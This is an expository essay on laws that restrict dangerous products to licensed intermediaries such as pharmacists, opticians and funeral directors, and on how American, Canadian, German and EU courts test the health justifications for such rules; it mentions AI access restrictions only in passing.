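# Restricting Dangerous Products to Licensed Intermediaries: Health Grounds, Court Tests and Access to Advanced AI

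## What a licensed gatekeeper does and how courts judge one

Many dangerous products reach the public only through licence holders. Pharmacists dispense strong medicines, registered dealers sell guns, and approved laboratories handle lethal germs. Some AI companies have recently begun to reserve their most capable models for customers whose identity and purpose they have checked. Governments mostly defend such arrangements on grounds of health or safety. Buyers who cannot get the product and sellers who may not sell it sometimes sue, and judges must then decide how much proof a health claim needs.

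A gatekeeper here is a person or firm whose approval or service a user must obtain before getting a product. A credential is the licence, registration, certification or identity check that makes someone eligible to sell, authorise or use it. Legal scholars also use "gatekeeper" in a related debate about liability. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined when the law should hold people, such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud, liable for misconduct that they could have prevented but neither committed nor profited from. An accountant in that role protects outsiders from the client, whereas a pharmacist often protects the client from the product, and protecting the client is harder to justify.

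### Three restrictions in one prescription

The most familiar gatekeepers control patients' access to prescription medicines. The main American rule is in the U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*. It covers any drug that is "not safe for use except under the supervision of a practitioner" with a licence, whether because of its toxicity, the way patients take it, or the other precautions its use requires. A pharmacist may dispense such a drug only on a licensed practitioner's prescription.

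That transaction combines separate restrictions. The law limits who may sell by requiring licences for wholesalers and retail pharmacies. This gives inspectors a business they can visit and close, but it doesn't establish whether the drug suits a particular customer. The law also limits who may authorise a purchase. A prescriber assesses each patient individually, which is a more discerning control but a more expensive one, since everybody needs an appointment, including people the drug would never have hurt. And the law can limit who may use a product, regardless of what the seller or doctor thinks, as it does with age limits. Federal law requires proof of age for certain medicines that pharmacists sell, as the Supreme Court noted in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), a case about pornographic websites that is important for identity checks of every kind.

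Lawmakers can tighten or loosen each restriction without changing the others. *21 USC 829* requires a written prescription, except in emergencies, for drugs in Schedule II, a federal list of medicines with a high potential for abuse. It also forbids refills, so the patient has to go back to the prescriber every time. The US health secretary may lift a drug's prescription requirement when it is no longer needed to protect public health, and the drug then stays on sale without a prescriber's involvement.

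### What the health rationale assumes

The health rationale is the claim that preventing injury, illness or death justifies a restriction. Applied to a gatekeeper, it rests on five premises:

- The product is dangerous.
- Ordinary buyers cannot manage the danger, or some of them will misuse the product.
- The gatekeeper can tell safe from unsafe use.
- The gatekeeper will act on that knowledge.
- The harm that the restriction prevents exceeds the harm of lost access.

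Any of these can fail while the rest hold. A product can be very dangerous and the gatekeeper useless.

Whether buyers can manage a danger depends largely on what they know. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2018/958* (2018) sets out how member states should assess new restrictions on professions. It starts from the premise that professionals usually have technical knowledge that consumers may lack, and has states consider whether science and technology have narrowed or widened that gap. A restriction may therefore become easier or harder to justify over time. For example, a rule that made sense when only specialists could read a test result may make less sense once consumers can read it too.

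Separately, a gatekeeper's own knowledge depends on examining the patient. The U.S. Code exempts properly prescribed drugs from most labelling rules, but not when a business dispenses them on a diagnosis made by mail, presumably because nobody there has examined the patient.

Gatekeepers who can tell safe from unsafe use do not always do so. In *United States v. Moore* (1975), the Supreme Court considered the case of a licensed physician who prescribed large quantities of methadone, an addictive drug used to treat heroin addiction, without adequately examining the patients. Because the fee rose with the quantity prescribed, the physician earned more by writing prescriptions that the law relied on physicians to refuse. Gatekeepers can also keep out more people than safety requires. The European Union directive called for independent assessments because professional bodies, though they know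 local conditions well, could make choices that favour established firms over newcomers.

American tobacco law shows how to account for lost access when restricting a product. Under a 2009 statute, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must weigh a new tobacco product's risks and benefits to the whole population, counting both the smokers who would stop using existing products and the non-smokers who would take up the new one. The Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L. L. C.* (2025) concerned flavoured e-cigarettes, which offer smokers a potentially safer alternative to cigarettes but also appeal strongly to the young. Keeping them off the market may protect teenagers while denying smokers that alternative. The statute governs which products may be sold, not who may supply them, but restricting a product to licensed gatekeepers requires the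 same weighing of risks and benefits.

### Harm to the buyer and harm to other people

John Stuart Mill discussed an early version of the problem in *On Liberty* (1859), using the sale of poisons. He began with someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time for a warning, an officer may pull the person back, because nobody wants to fall into the river. But if harm is only possible, Mill thought that only the person crossing could judge whether the risk was worth taking. The officer should then give a warning but not stop the person, unless the person is a child or delirious.

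A restriction that protects only the buyer faces this objection. Defending it requires at least some paternalism, the belief that the state or the pharmacist may override a competent adult's choice for that adult's own good. A restriction that prevents third-party harm, meaning harm to people other than the product's user, can be defended without that belief, because the victim of a poisoning never agreed to the risk. The state can protect potential victims without judging how the buyer should live.

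Mill argued that interference can be unwise even when likely damage to others makes it permissible. He considered the power to prevent crimes much easier to abuse than the power to punish them, because almost any freedom could help somebody commit some offence. Poisons also had useful purposes, and a restriction aimed at murderers would affect every other buyer too. (Products with both protective and harmful uses are now called "dual-use".) Requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale would make poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to obtain for legitimate uses. Mill preferred that sellers keep a register of the time of each sale, the buyer's name and address, the quality and quantity of the poison and the purpose the buyer gave, with a witness present if there was no prescription. He thought this would barely inconvenience honest buyers while making it hard for a poisoner to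 escape detection.

A register deters only people who fear getting caught, and it helps mostly after the victim is dead. It works better against a poisoner with one target than against someone who could kill thousands. Any gatekeeper guarding against harm to third parties must also judge the buyer's intentions. A doctor can tell from a patient's history whether a dose is safe, but there is less evidence of what a buyer intends, and a buyer who means harm will lie. So although a restriction is easier to justify morally when it protects third parties rather than the buyer, it is harder for the gatekeeper to apply.

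European law makes a distinction similar to Mill's. Where a rule protects only consumers, and the risk is limited to the professional and the customer, the European Union directive requires states to consider a milder measure than reserving the work to professionals. For instance, a state might protect a job title or keep a public register, and let customers choose whether to pay for a qualified person. States can reserve the work where there is a risk of serious harm to interests such as public health.

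### Five legal tests

Judges decide these cases by applying one of a few established tests, which differ in how much doubt they allow and in which side loses when doubt remains.

Rational-basis review is the most lenient American test, under which a law stands if any legitimate reason could plausibly support it. The Supreme Court held in *Federal Communications Commission v. Beach Communications, Inc.* (1993) that the challenger has to defeat every conceivable justification, including those no legislator mentioned. The appeals court in that cable television case had found no rational basis in the record, was "unable to imagine" one, and told the agency to find more facts, but the Supreme Court upheld the law.

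Intermediate scrutiny is stricter. The law must advance an important interest without burdening much more than necessary, and the government ordinarily has to show that it does. The law doesn't have to be the least restrictive measure available.

Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The law normally fails if there is a less restrictive alternative, meaning a measure that would protect as well while limiting access less. In *Paxton*, the Supreme Court counted only one free-speech case in which it had held that a law triggered strict scrutiny and passed it. That law banned material support for foreign terrorist organisations. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, called the test highly rigorous but not fatal, and thought the Texas law before the Court might well survive it.

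European courts test whether a restriction is proportionate. It must be suitable for its aim, consistent, and no more restrictive than necessary, and it must not discriminate by nationality. The state bears the burden of proof and must provide specific evidence of a genuine risk, though not necessarily a dedicated study. Under the European Union directive, a measure counts as suitable only if the state pursues its aim consistently and systematically, for instance by treating similar risks in comparable ways. But human life and health rank first among the interests that the treaties protect, and a state may choose stricter protection than its neighbours.

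Arbitrary-and-capricious review applies to decisions by US federal agencies rather than to statutes. Judges check whether the agency considered the required factors and explained its reasoning. The challenger must show that it did not, and judges may not substitute their own policy views for the agency's. An agency that changes its policy must also acknowledge the change, give good reasons for it and consider people who relied on the old policy. In *Wages and White Lion*, e-cigarette companies complained that the FDA had changed its demands for scientific evidence after they applied. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, largely because the FDA's guidance had been too noncommittal for the later demands to contradict it. The companies were already in a weak position because the tobacco statute requires the FDA to refuse a new product unless the applicant shows that selling it would be appropriate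 for the protection of public health.

### Why the choice of test often decides the case

*Paxton* clearly shows how the level of scrutiny can affect the outcome of a case. A 2023 Texas law requires commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked the law, partly because the state could have encouraged parents to install filtering software instead. The appeals court applied rational-basis review and let the law stand. The Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law by six votes to three. The challengers raised filtering software again, but the majority replied that under this test it would make no difference even if filters worked better.

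The judges disagreed about the right at stake. They all accepted that Texas could keep this material from children and that adults had a right to see it. The majority reasoned that adults have no right to avoid proving their age, so the check burdened their speech only incidentally. Kagan argued that a law that singles out speech by its content and burdens adults' access to it regulates that speech directly. The majority's reasoning applies narrowly, because it conceded that a content-based burden on fully protected speech faces the same level of scrutiny as a ban. An identity check therefore does not qualify for a lower level of scrutiny simply because it is an identity check.

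The test a court applies also depends on whether a rule affects constitutional rights other than free speech. A rule that only pharmacists may sell contraceptives affects such a right, while a rule about cable franchises generally does not. The middle test, intermediate scrutiny, also places some limits on states. Texas admitted that it could not require a sworn statement from a visitor's biological parent as proof of age, and the majority cited this as the kind of abuse that intermediate scrutiny would catch but rational-basis review would miss.

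### Four questions for any gatekeeper

A court's verdict is therefore limited evidence about safety. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), which *Paxton* relies on, the justices upheld a limit on selling sexual magazines to minors even though they doubted that the legislature's finding of harm was accepted science. For any restriction, it is worth asking separately how real the danger is and whom it threatens.

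The next question is whether this particular gatekeeper reduces the danger. The useful evidence compares people who get the product through the gatekeeper with similar people who get it some other way. Evidence that a medicine can kill does not show whether the gatekeeper reduces that risk.

Courts then ask whether a milder measure would do, usually a label, register, protected title or filter. Milder measures can also fail in court. The Texas law also required websites to display health warnings, and the trial court struck those down as well. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites*, nobody appealed that part of the ruling to the Supreme Court, so the warnings stayed blocked even though the identity check was upheld.

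People who fail the gatekeeper's check are not the only ones who lose access. Mill observed in *On Liberty*, writing about taxes on drink, that every increase in cost is a prohibition for those who cannot meet the new price, and the same is true of a doctor's fee or a day off work. Others could easily pass the check but stay away. Kagan expected some adults to give up lawful material rather than identify themselves to a website.

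## Opticians and contraceptives in the United States

Oklahoma passed a law on eyeglasses in 1953, and New York passed one on contraceptives in 1965. Both laws required buyers to go through licensed professionals, and the states defended the laws partly on health or safety grounds. Neither state had much evidence that this requirement prevented injuries. The Supreme Court upheld Oklahoma's law and struck down New York's.

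### Why patients rely on a doctor's licence

Licensing is easiest to justify for doctors. An 1882 West Virginia law required them to have a diploma from a reputable medical college, have ten years of continuous practice in the state before March 1881, or pass an examination by the board of health. A doctor named Dent had practised in Newburg only since 1876. The board did not consider Dent's college in Cincinnati reputable, and Dent never took the examination. A court fined Dent $50 for practising without a certificate.

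The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889). It reasoned that anyone may need a doctor but few people can judge how much a doctor knows, so patients have to rely on the licence. States could require any qualifications that suited the profession and that people could meet through reasonable study, and could add requirements as medicine advanced.

The credential did have to be relevant to the work. After the Civil War, Missouri had barred priests, teachers and lawyers from their professions unless they swore an oath about their past conduct and sympathies. The Supreme Court struck down the oath, largely because many of the acts it covered had no bearing on anyone's fitness to preach or practise law. A medical examination is clearly relevant to practising medicine, but it is less obvious that a doctor's training is relevant to replacing a broken spectacle frame.

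### Eyeglasses in Oklahoma

Three occupations shared the eyeglass trade. Ophthalmologists are physicians who specialise in the eye. Optometrists examine eyes for faults that glasses can correct, and recognise diseases without treating them. Opticians grind lenses, fill prescriptions and fit frames. Oklahoma forbade opticians to fit or duplicate lenses without a written prescription from an ophthalmologist or optometrist. A customer with a broken frame therefore needed a prescription to have an optician put the old lenses into a new one. The law also banned advertisements for frames and barred retail stores from renting space to eye examiners. It exempted sellers of ready-to-wear glasses, which customers chose for themselves from a counter.

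The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma heard detailed evidence about this work in *Lee Optical of Oklahoma v. Williamson* (1954). Written prescriptions almost never told the optician how to fit the glasses to the face. To copy a lens, an optician put it, or even a fragment of it, into a lensometer, a machine that measured its power and gave the result as a prescription. A witness who demonstrated the machine said that any reasonably intelligent person could learn to use it within several hours. When ophthalmologists checked finished glasses, a clerk operated it for them.

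The court concluded that opticians as a group were better qualified for these tasks than the professionals whose permission they now needed. Badly fitted glasses could cause discomfort and poor vision, but the evidence indicated that they did no permanent injury. Customers who wanted new frames or duplicate lenses had already had their eyes examined for the original pair. Oklahoma had exempted ready-to-wear glasses, which were probably riskier because their buyers might never have had an examination. "The legislature must not blow both hot and cold!" the court wrote. If opticians needed more skill, the state could have set standards for them.

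The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955) while accepting much of the evidence behind it. It admitted that the law might impose a "needless, wasteful requirement in many cases". But some prescriptions contained directions that mattered for fitting, and the legislature might have thought this common enough to require a prescription every time. Or it might have wanted people to have their eyes examined more often, because an examination can reveal an undiagnosed disease.

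The argument about eye examinations fits the law poorly, because an optician who had the customer's old prescription on file could go ahead without a new examination. The Court acknowledged this but said that a law need not be logically consistent with its aims in every respect. On ready-to-wear glasses, it said that a legislature could tackle a problem one step at a time, and that perhaps few people in Oklahoma bought them. The Court did not require evidence that any legislator had considered these reasons, and it said that voters who disliked the law could elect a different legislature.

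This is rational-basis review at its most deferential. The trial court had found that the gatekeeper was ineffective, but the Supreme Court considered only whether someone could reasonably have believed otherwise.

### Caskets and the protection of an industry

It is easy to suspect that the Oklahoma law was meant to protect optometrists' income. The trial court found that it took away a substantial and profitable part of the opticians' business. At the Supreme Court, the American Optometric Association argued for the law and the Guild of Prescription Opticians against it. Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether such a motive is enough on its own to justify a law. The clearest cases concern caskets, because the health reasons for restricting their sale are so weak.

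In 1972, Tennessee began allowing only licensed funeral directors to sell caskets. Qualifying took two years, and students testified that caskets and urns made up no more than five percent of the course at the state's only accredited mortuary school. Nathaniel Craigmiles and a partner opened a casket shop in Chattanooga in March 1999. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee recorded in *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2000) that they sold steel caskets for $495 to $985 until the state ordered them to stop that July. The court also found that funeral homes generally marked up caskets by 250 to 600 percent. Six of the seven members of the board that shut the shop were licensed funeral directors, according to *IJ Victory Puts A Nail In State-Imposed Casket Monopoly*, a newsletter article by the Institute for Justice, whose lawyers represented the sellers.

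Tennessee argued that a leaking casket could expose mourners and groundwater to bacteria. The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court in *Craigmiles v. Giles* (2002), compared this claim with the rest of the state's law. Tennessee didn't require a casket at all, even for someone who had died of a contagious disease. A friend could give the family a homemade casket but could not sell them one. The state set no safety standards for the caskets funeral directors chose, and the evidence showed that funeral directors' caskets cost more than the shops', but not that they were more protective. Because of the higher prices, a family with a fixed budget might even end up with a worse casket.

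Tennessee also claimed that funeral directors knew how to treat grieving customers. But people who bought from a casket shop still needed a funeral director to handle the body. The court concluded that the law's real purpose was to shield funeral directors from competition, and held that this was not legitimate. The law therefore did not survive even rational-basis review, a test that very few laws fail.

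Two years later, the Tenth Circuit upheld a nearly identical Oklahoma law in *Powers v. Harris* (2004). The law required anyone selling caskets to bereaved families to complete sixty credit hours of college courses and a year's apprenticeship that included embalming twenty-five bodies. The trial court had found that less than five percent of the required training concerned selling caskets. Oklahoma defended the law only as consumer protection, but the majority held that a state may protect an industry within its borders for the industry's own sake, as long as it breaks no other federal law or constitutional provision. The judges thought that *Lee Optical* practically settled the matter, and they feared that the opposite rule would endanger the licensing of doctors and electricians, along with every subsidy meant to attract jobs. The casket sellers' allies had introduced a reform bill in the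 Oklahoma House three times, and it had died in committee each time, but the majority observed that the Constitution does not guarantee political success.

Judge Timothy Tymkovich agreed that the law should stand but rejected this reasoning. He argued that in every case the majority cited, the courts had found some benefit to the public as well as to the favoured business. In his view, Oklahoma's law passed that test because the board had used its powers against funeral directors who abused their customers. In *St. Joseph Abbey v. Castille* (2013), the Fifth Circuit sided with the Sixth and ruled for Louisiana monks who made plain wooden caskets and wanted to sell them without becoming funeral directors. The Supreme Court declined to hear that case, so the disagreement remains.

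Tymkovich's reading of *Lee Optical* is more convincing. The justices in 1955 gave health reasons for the prescription rule, and never held that enriching optometrists would have been enough to justify it. For most health restrictions, the disagreement over industry protection matters little, because a state that can name a plausible health benefit should win in all three courts. How closely judges examine that benefit matters more. The Sixth Circuit compared Tennessee's health claim with the risks the state allowed elsewhere, much as the Oklahoma trial court had done with ready-to-wear glasses. The Supreme Court had given such inconsistencies almost no weight. The two decisions are perhaps compatible, because a prescription did occasionally help an optician, while a funeral director's licence did nothing to make a casket safer.

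### Nonprescription contraceptives in New York

New York allowed only licensed pharmacists to sell contraceptives to people aged 16 or over. It forbade sales to anyone younger and banned all advertising and display. A North Carolina mail-order company that sold contraceptives to New Yorkers challenged the law on behalf of itself and its customers. In *Carey v. Population Services International* (1977), seven of the nine justices voted against the pharmacist rule as it applied to nonprescription products.

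The Supreme Court had already held that the Constitution protects a person's decision whether to have a child. New York argued that the Court's earlier rulings established no right of access to contraceptives. Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, accepted that there was no separate right of access, but reasoned that people need access to exercise their right to decide. A rule that substantially limited access therefore faced strict scrutiny, just as a ban would.

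Brennan identified three burdens. Pharmacies were a small fraction of the shops that could have sold contraceptives, so the products were harder to get. Buyers had less privacy when choosing and paying, particularly as they could not order by post. And with fewer sellers there was less chance of price competition. The majority gave no figures for any of this. Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, could not believe that the rule would significantly hinder anyone who was determined to buy. Justice Lewis Powell, who voted against the rule, thought that the ban on mail order was a heavy burden but wanted evidence before saying the same about a limit on the kinds of shop. They had a point about the missing evidence. But New York had very little to put on the other side:

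- Protecting health could not justify the rule for contraceptives that were not hazardous. Federal and state laws already regulated hazardous drugs and devices.
- The state did not want young people selling contraceptives, yet it let pharmacies employ minors as sales clerks.
- It argued that customers could ask a pharmacist about the quality of different products. Nothing in the record suggested that pharmacists were "particularly qualified" to advise on nonmedical contraceptives, or that buyers needed such advice more than buyers of other nonprescription goods did.
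- It argued that pharmacists would prevent tampering. It did not explain why they would protect sealed packages better than other shopkeepers, or why contraceptives needed this protection more than other products.
- Limiting sales to pharmacists made the rest of the law easier to enforce, but the Court held that administrative convenience could not justify invading a fundamental right.

The finding about advice applies well beyond contraceptives. Pharmacists know more about medicines than supermarket cashiers do, but the Court wanted evidence that they knew more about these particular products and that customers needed the knowledge. Oklahoma had won in *Lee Optical* despite a much worse record, in which the trial court found that the gatekeepers were less capable than the people they supervised.

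The Court struck down the pharmacist rule only for nonprescription contraceptives, which it repeatedly described as nonhazardous. It said that other restrictions might be reasonable ways to control quality, and it expressed no view on vending machines. In a part of the opinion that three other justices joined, Brennan wrote that choosing a nonhazardous contraceptive required no medical judgement. A state could presumably still require a doctor or pharmacist where a product was dangerous and professional supervision reduced the danger. The Court did not say how large the danger would have to be or how much proof it would expect.

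### *Carey* after *Dobbs*

*Carey* became less secure in 2022, when the Supreme Court's decision in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* overruled *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that recognised a right to abortion. In *Carey*, Brennan applied the same test to limits on access as to bans, a rule he took from abortion cases that followed *Roe*.

The *Dobbs* majority said its decision cast no doubt on precedents that did not concern abortion, and distinguished the contraception cases because they did not involve the destruction of potential life. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing alone, wanted the Court to reconsider *Griswold v. Connecticut*, the 1965 decision that protected married couples' use of contraceptives and on which *Carey* relied. The three dissenting justices doubted the majority's assurance. They argued that a right to contraception would have trouble passing the majority's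 test, which protected rights the Constitution does not mention only if they had deep roots in American history.

*Carey* still binds lower courts. If the Supreme Court abandoned the underlying right, courts would review a pharmacist-only rule as leniently as the Court reviewed Oklahoma's prescription rule. *Dobbs* applied the same lenient review to abortion laws, so *Carey* offers little help to anyone challenging the limits on who may supply mifepristone, an abortion drug.

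### Unapproved drugs and medical cannabis

Even a need far more urgent than a customer's need for new frames may not create a constitutional right. In *Abigail Alliance v. von Eschenbach* (2007), a group representing terminally ill patients sought access to experimental drugs. Its claim was limited to patients with no approved treatment left and to drugs that had passed the first phase of human trials, which tests basic safety on a small number of people. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted the group's constitutional claim in 2006, but the full court reversed that ruling by eight votes to two.

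The majority found no historical right to use unproven medicines, and it found a long history of drug regulation. Without a fundamental right, the Alliance had to show that the restriction had no rational basis, and it could not. A drug that has passed one small trial may still kill people or do nothing for them, so the government could reasonably want to know more before patients took it outside a study. The dissenters thought the majority had described the right too narrowly, and that the patients were claiming an old and familiar right to try to save their own lives.

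The objection to paternalism is strongest here because these patients would bear nearly all the risk themselves, and many did not have long to live. The government's best reply was that if people can get a drug without joining a trial, fewer may join, and future patients would suffer because nobody would find out whether the drug works. Congress later sided partly with the patients in the Right to Try Act of 2018, which lets some people with life-threatening illnesses obtain such drugs without the FDA's permission if a doctor and the manufacturer agree.

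Canadian patients did better in *Allard v. Canada* (2016). Since 2001, people with medical approval to use cannabis had been allowed to grow their own or have someone grow it for them. New regulations in 2013 phased out home growing and made licensed commercial producers the only lawful source. Three patients from British Columbia, and a spouse who held a licence to grow cannabis for one of them, sued under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Section 7 lets the state take away liberty or security of the person only in accordance with "principles of fundamental justice", which Canadian courts interpret to rule out arbitrary and overbroad laws.

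The government warned of fires, mould, burglaries and diversion to the illegal market. Judge Michael Phelan of the Federal Court found much of this evidence unpersuasive. He found that patients could grow cannabis at home with limited risk to the public, and that ordinary precautions, such as safe wiring and ventilation, addressed many of the dangers. Some patients could not afford the licensed producers' prices or reliably get the strains that worked for them. Phelan held that the restriction was arbitrary and broader than necessary, and gave the government six months to replace the regulations. The government replaced them that August, and patients could again register to grow their own.

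### What decided the cases

In these cases, the courts first decided whether the buyer or seller had a constitutional right that called for more than lenient review, and that decision largely determined how much the government had to prove. Neither the product's danger nor the buyer's need explains the results. The Tenth Circuit let Oklahoma restrict the sale of caskets, which are almost harmless, and people who wanted to buy contraceptives by post won even though dying patients lost.

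Both cases could have come out differently if the Court had swapped the tests. Oklahoma's case would have been much weaker under the test in *Carey*, given the finding that a person could learn to use a lensometer in a few hours. A court applying the *Lee Optical* test to New York's law could have upheld it by imagining a buyer with a question for the pharmacist. Powell thought that the pharmacist rule had no rational justification once the Court had struck down the age limit, but that is hard to reconcile with the latitude that Oklahoma received. Other rights can also trigger closer review. Licensed therapists, for example, can invoke freedom of speech when a state regulates what they say to clients, but that right did not help opticians who wanted to replace a lens.

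When a court examines a restriction closely, evidence of how people fared without the gatekeeper is valuable. Canadian patients had been growing cannabis for more than a decade, so Phelan could examine what had gone wrong. Oklahoma's opticians had used lensometers for years before the 1953 law, but the Supreme Court gave that history little weight. The patients in *Abigail Alliance* had no comparable evidence because the clinical trials that might have supplied it were unfinished. If a government restricts a product before many people have used it, challengers will therefore find it harder to prove the restriction unnecessary, even if it is.

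The challengers in *Carey* and *Allard* also asked for less than the Abigail Alliance did. The courts removed limits on who could supply the products but left the medical checks in place. New York could still require prescriptions for hazardous contraceptives, and Canadians still needed a medical practitioner's approval to use cannabis. The Abigail Alliance wanted dying patients to have drugs before regulators had finished assessing them, so a ruling in its favour would have set aside the safety assessment itself.

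## Pharmacies and opticians in European law

American judges choose a lenient or a strict test before they look closely at the evidence. European judges test almost any restriction for proportionality, but they too vary how much proof they demand. Pharmacies and opticians' shops illustrate this well because judges have ruled on who may open one, who may own one, how it may deliver its products and what it may charge.

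### A second pharmacy in Traunreut

In July 1956, a licensed pharmacist working as an employee in Bavaria applied to open a pharmacy in Traunreut, a town of about 6,000 people that already had one. Bavarian law allowed a new pharmacy only if it served the public interest in the supply of medicines, if it would be viable, and if it would not weaken nearby pharmacies so much that they could no longer operate properly.

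The government of Upper Bavaria refused because it thought a pharmacy needed at least 7,000 to 8,000 residents and expected a competitor to cost the existing one about 40 percent of its sales. It also objected on health grounds, because in its experience pharmacists in financial trouble were more likely to hand over medicines without a prescription and to supply too much of a narcotic.

The pharmacist relied on Article 12 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, which protects the free choice of an occupation. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Apotheken-decision* (1958) distinguished three levels of restriction:

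- Rules on how people practise an occupation need only a sensible reason connected with the common good. They fail if they are excessively burdensome.
- Personal qualifications, such as training, must protect an especially important public interest and be in proportion to what the job requires. The judges considered them fair because they are the same for everyone, and people know about them before choosing the occupation.
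- Limits unrelated to the applicant, such as a cap on the number of pharmacies, are the hardest to justify, because a fully trained candidate can do nothing to satisfy them. The state must generally prove that they avert serious dangers to a paramount public interest, or that such dangers are highly probable.

A legislature has to start with the mildest level and may move to a stricter one only if the milder one would very probably fail. The judges were especially wary of limits unrelated to the applicant because they suspected that such limits often protect established businesses from competition, and that aim could never justify a limit.

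Bavaria's rule was a limit of this kind. Nobody disputed that public health was important enough to justify one, so the case depended on Bavaria's prediction of what would happen without the rule. Bavaria argued that if every qualified pharmacist could open a pharmacy, pharmacies would multiply and crowd into city centres. Competition would leave many of them too poor to keep proper stocks, check their goods and hire qualified staff. Bavaria also argued that more outlets and advertising would encourage people to take too many pills.

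The German Federal Constitutional Court heard experts on each part of this prediction and did not believe it. Switzerland let pharmacists open where they liked, and the system in its German-speaking areas was otherwise much like Germany's. The head of the Swiss public health office and the secretary of the Swiss pharmacists' association described shortcomings, but the judges concluded that none endangered health.

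Bavaria itself had also tried free entry in the late 1940s, on the orders of the American occupation authorities. Pharmacists opened 436 new pharmacies, adding to the 768 that already existed. The judges did not treat that growth as a forecast, because the war had held back new pharmacies and refugees had increased the population. But no pharmacy had gone bankrupt, and a federal official testified that even those close to bankruptcy showed no marked increase in misconduct. Opening a pharmacy also cost at least 50,000 marks, which would make most pharmacists think carefully first.

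Bavaria's practice did not fit its theory either. If low sales made pharmacists dangerous, the authorities should have monitored existing pharmacies too, particularly when someone inherited or bought one, but they checked only new ones. They had suggested that the applicant take over a country pharmacy with sales of about 55,000 marks, which was less than the applicant expected to earn in Traunreut.

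The judges then listed milder measures that dealt with the dangers nearer their source. Industry made most medicines by then, yet no law required manufacturers to have any expertise, and drugstores and other shops freely sold many medicines. The state could supervise manufacturers, discipline careless pharmacists through professional courts, and reserve the sale of medicines to pharmacies. Whether an alternative is less restrictive depends on whose freedom the court is considering. A pharmacy monopoly would not have been mild for drugstore owners, but the judges counted it as mild because they were protecting a qualified pharmacist's freedom to enter the profession, which the monopoly left intact.

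The Court declared the Bavarian rule void. Every qualified pharmacist in Germany could now open a pharmacy, but the qualification itself remained.

### Who may own a pharmacy

German law also required the owner of a pharmacy to be a pharmacist. In June 2006, the health ministry of the German state of Saarland nevertheless licensed DocMorris, a Dutch mail-order pharmacy, to run a branch in Saarbrücken on condition that an employed pharmacist managed it personally. Local pharmacists and their associations sued. The ministry replied that it had to ignore the ownership rule because the rule violated freedom of establishment, the right to set up a business in another member state of the European Union (EU). Lafontaine (2006), in *National Law on Pharmacies and its Non-Application*, presented the licence as a step towards achieving that freedom.

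The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, disagreed and upheld the German rule in *Apothekerkammer des Saarlandes and Others* (2009). On the same day, 19 May, in *Commission of the European Communities v Italian Republic* (2009), it upheld a similar Italian rule that the European Commission, the EU's executive, had challenged. It gave almost the same reasons in both cases.

The judges accepted that the rule was a restriction, since it kept everyone but pharmacists out of the business, so it had to be proportionate. Germany and Italy wanted to ensure a reliable supply of good-quality medicines, which the judges treated as part of protecting public health. They reasoned that medicines differ from most goods because someone who takes one unnecessarily or incorrectly may suffer serious harm without realising it at the time. Overuse also wastes public money, because health insurers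 in most member states pay for prescriptions.

These risks justified reserving the sale of medicines to pharmacists. The judges relied on professional independence to justify reserving ownership as well. A pharmacist who owns a pharmacy also wants to make a profit, but the judges presumed that training, experience and professional responsibility moderate that wish. A pharmacist who breaks the rules can lose a career as well as an investment. Other owners lack these restraints. A manufacturer might press the pharmacists it employs to promote its products. An ordinary investor might press them to clear old stock, or might cut costs in ways that affected patients.

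Nobody had shown that company-owned pharmacies harmed more people, but the judges held that when it is uncertain whether health risks exist or how large they are, a state may take precautions "without having to wait until the reality of those risks becomes fully apparent". They also relied on each state's freedom to choose its own level of protection.

The judges noted that some member states already let non-pharmacists own pharmacies and put employed pharmacists in charge. They did not ask how patients in those states had fared, although the German judges had asked this about Switzerland in 1958.

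### Why hiring a pharmacist was not enough

DocMorris and the Commission proposed milder measures: a duty to have a pharmacist present, compulsory insurance, and inspections backed by penalties. The judges thought employed pharmacists might find it hard to resist an employer's instructions, so a state could fear that rules protecting their independence would fail in practice. Insurance would pay patients after an injury but would not stop an owner from pressuring staff. The Commission had argued for inspections only in general terms and had not described a specific system that would work as well as the ownership rule.

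This last answer put a heavy burden on the challengers. A state must normally justify its restriction with specific evidence, but here Germany and Italy needed only a plausible fear. Their opponents had to design a substitute and show that it would be equally effective, which hardly anyone could do. Excluding a class of owners always removes their influence more completely than supervising them would, so a state that is allowed to reduce a risk as far as possible can nearly always argue that the milder measure leaves some of it.

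It was reasonable to fear that employed pharmacists would be less independent, since one who might lose a job for refusing a sale is in a weaker position than one who owns the shop. But an owner profits from every unnecessary sale, while a salaried employee may not. The German judges had observed in 1958 that even professionals in perfectly secure positions break their duties for money. They too had trusted in professional ethics, but as a reason to let more pharmacists compete. The argument about independence would be much stronger with evidence about which kind of pharmacist refuses more improper sales, but the 2009 judgments contain none.

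### Exceptions and the consistency requirement

Because a state must pursue its aim consistently, judges can test whether it believes its own health argument. Two months before the pharmacy rulings, in *Hartlauer*, the same court had ruled against Austria for making new dental clinics prove they were needed while exempting group practices that offered the same services. Bavaria's rule had a similar flaw in 1958.

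The ownership rules also had exceptions. In Germany, a pharmacist's heirs could keep the pharmacy for twelve months before they had to sell it, hospitals could run internal pharmacies, and a pharmacist could own up to three branches besides the main pharmacy. The judges accepted all three exceptions. A qualified pharmacist had to run the business for the heirs, and hospital pharmacies supplied the hospital rather than the public.

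The branches were harder to justify, because an employed pharmacist managed each one, as DocMorris had planned for Saarbrücken. The judges distinguished them from DocMorris's plan because another pharmacist owned them, set their commercial policy and had to be near enough to supervise them.

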